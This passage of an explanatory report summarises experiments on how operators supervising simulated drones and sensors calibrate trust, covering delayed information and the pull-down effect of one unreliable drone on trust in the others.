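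Clare expected the high line on the graph to make people intervene more. It had no significant effect on how often they intervened or on the area they covered, but it lowered their confidence in their own performance by 30%. In written comments, 79% of people with the high line described frustration or pressure, compared with 13% of those with the low line. One person with the low line said, "I probably slacked off because of it."

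Late information may have done more harm. Each participant flew one mission with the graph two minutes behind. After receiving intelligence about unknown targets they had found, participants correctly relabeled 52.6% of them in that mission, compared with 71.4% when the graph was up to date. The area covered did not change significantly. Clare could not find a clear reason for the difference in relabeling, since the graph did not show targets and operators' other actions were similar.

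A more useful history for an information-driven sensor would compare its predictions with its results. If the system predicted a 42% chance of a positive report for each of 100 separate looks, about 32 to 52 should be positive. A count of 20 would suggest that its belief or its sensor model is wrong, an error that a graph of the area covered would not reveal.

### One unreliable drone among several

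Confidence information matters most when some sensors are more reliable than others. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) studied this with 161 students who supervised four simulated drones. Software labeled the vehicles in the drones' photographs as friendly or enemy. The students could accept a label immediately or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. Some students had four drones whose labels were always right, while the others had one drone whose labels were right only 70% of the time.

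Half of the students knew each drone's accuracy in advance and got feedback after every answer, while the rest got neither. Among students with an unreliable drone, those without the information trusted all four drones about equally. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, because one bad drone lowers trust in the good ones. The four drones were right 92.5% of the time on average, so an operator who applied that figure to each would trust the bad drone too much and the other three too little.

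Students who had the information gave the unreliable drone a lower trust rating than the others, but their decisions did not improve much. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of each drone's accuracy may not remove the effect. The students received the accuracy figures and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which changed their trust.

Experienced operators may be less susceptible. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots flew six missions with four drones each in a realistic cockpit simulator. They had to watch the drones for errors, report unusual behavior and choose one drone for a strike. Four of the missions included an unreliable drone.

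The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other drones. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities, which might have helped the pilots tell them apart, had no significant effect.

With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons says other studies need to repeat it. The difference in tasks may also matter as much as experience. The pilots' job included finding the faulty drone, while the students classified vehicles and could check a label only by spending time on a photograph. Giving students the pilots' task would help show whether training or instructions protected the pilots.
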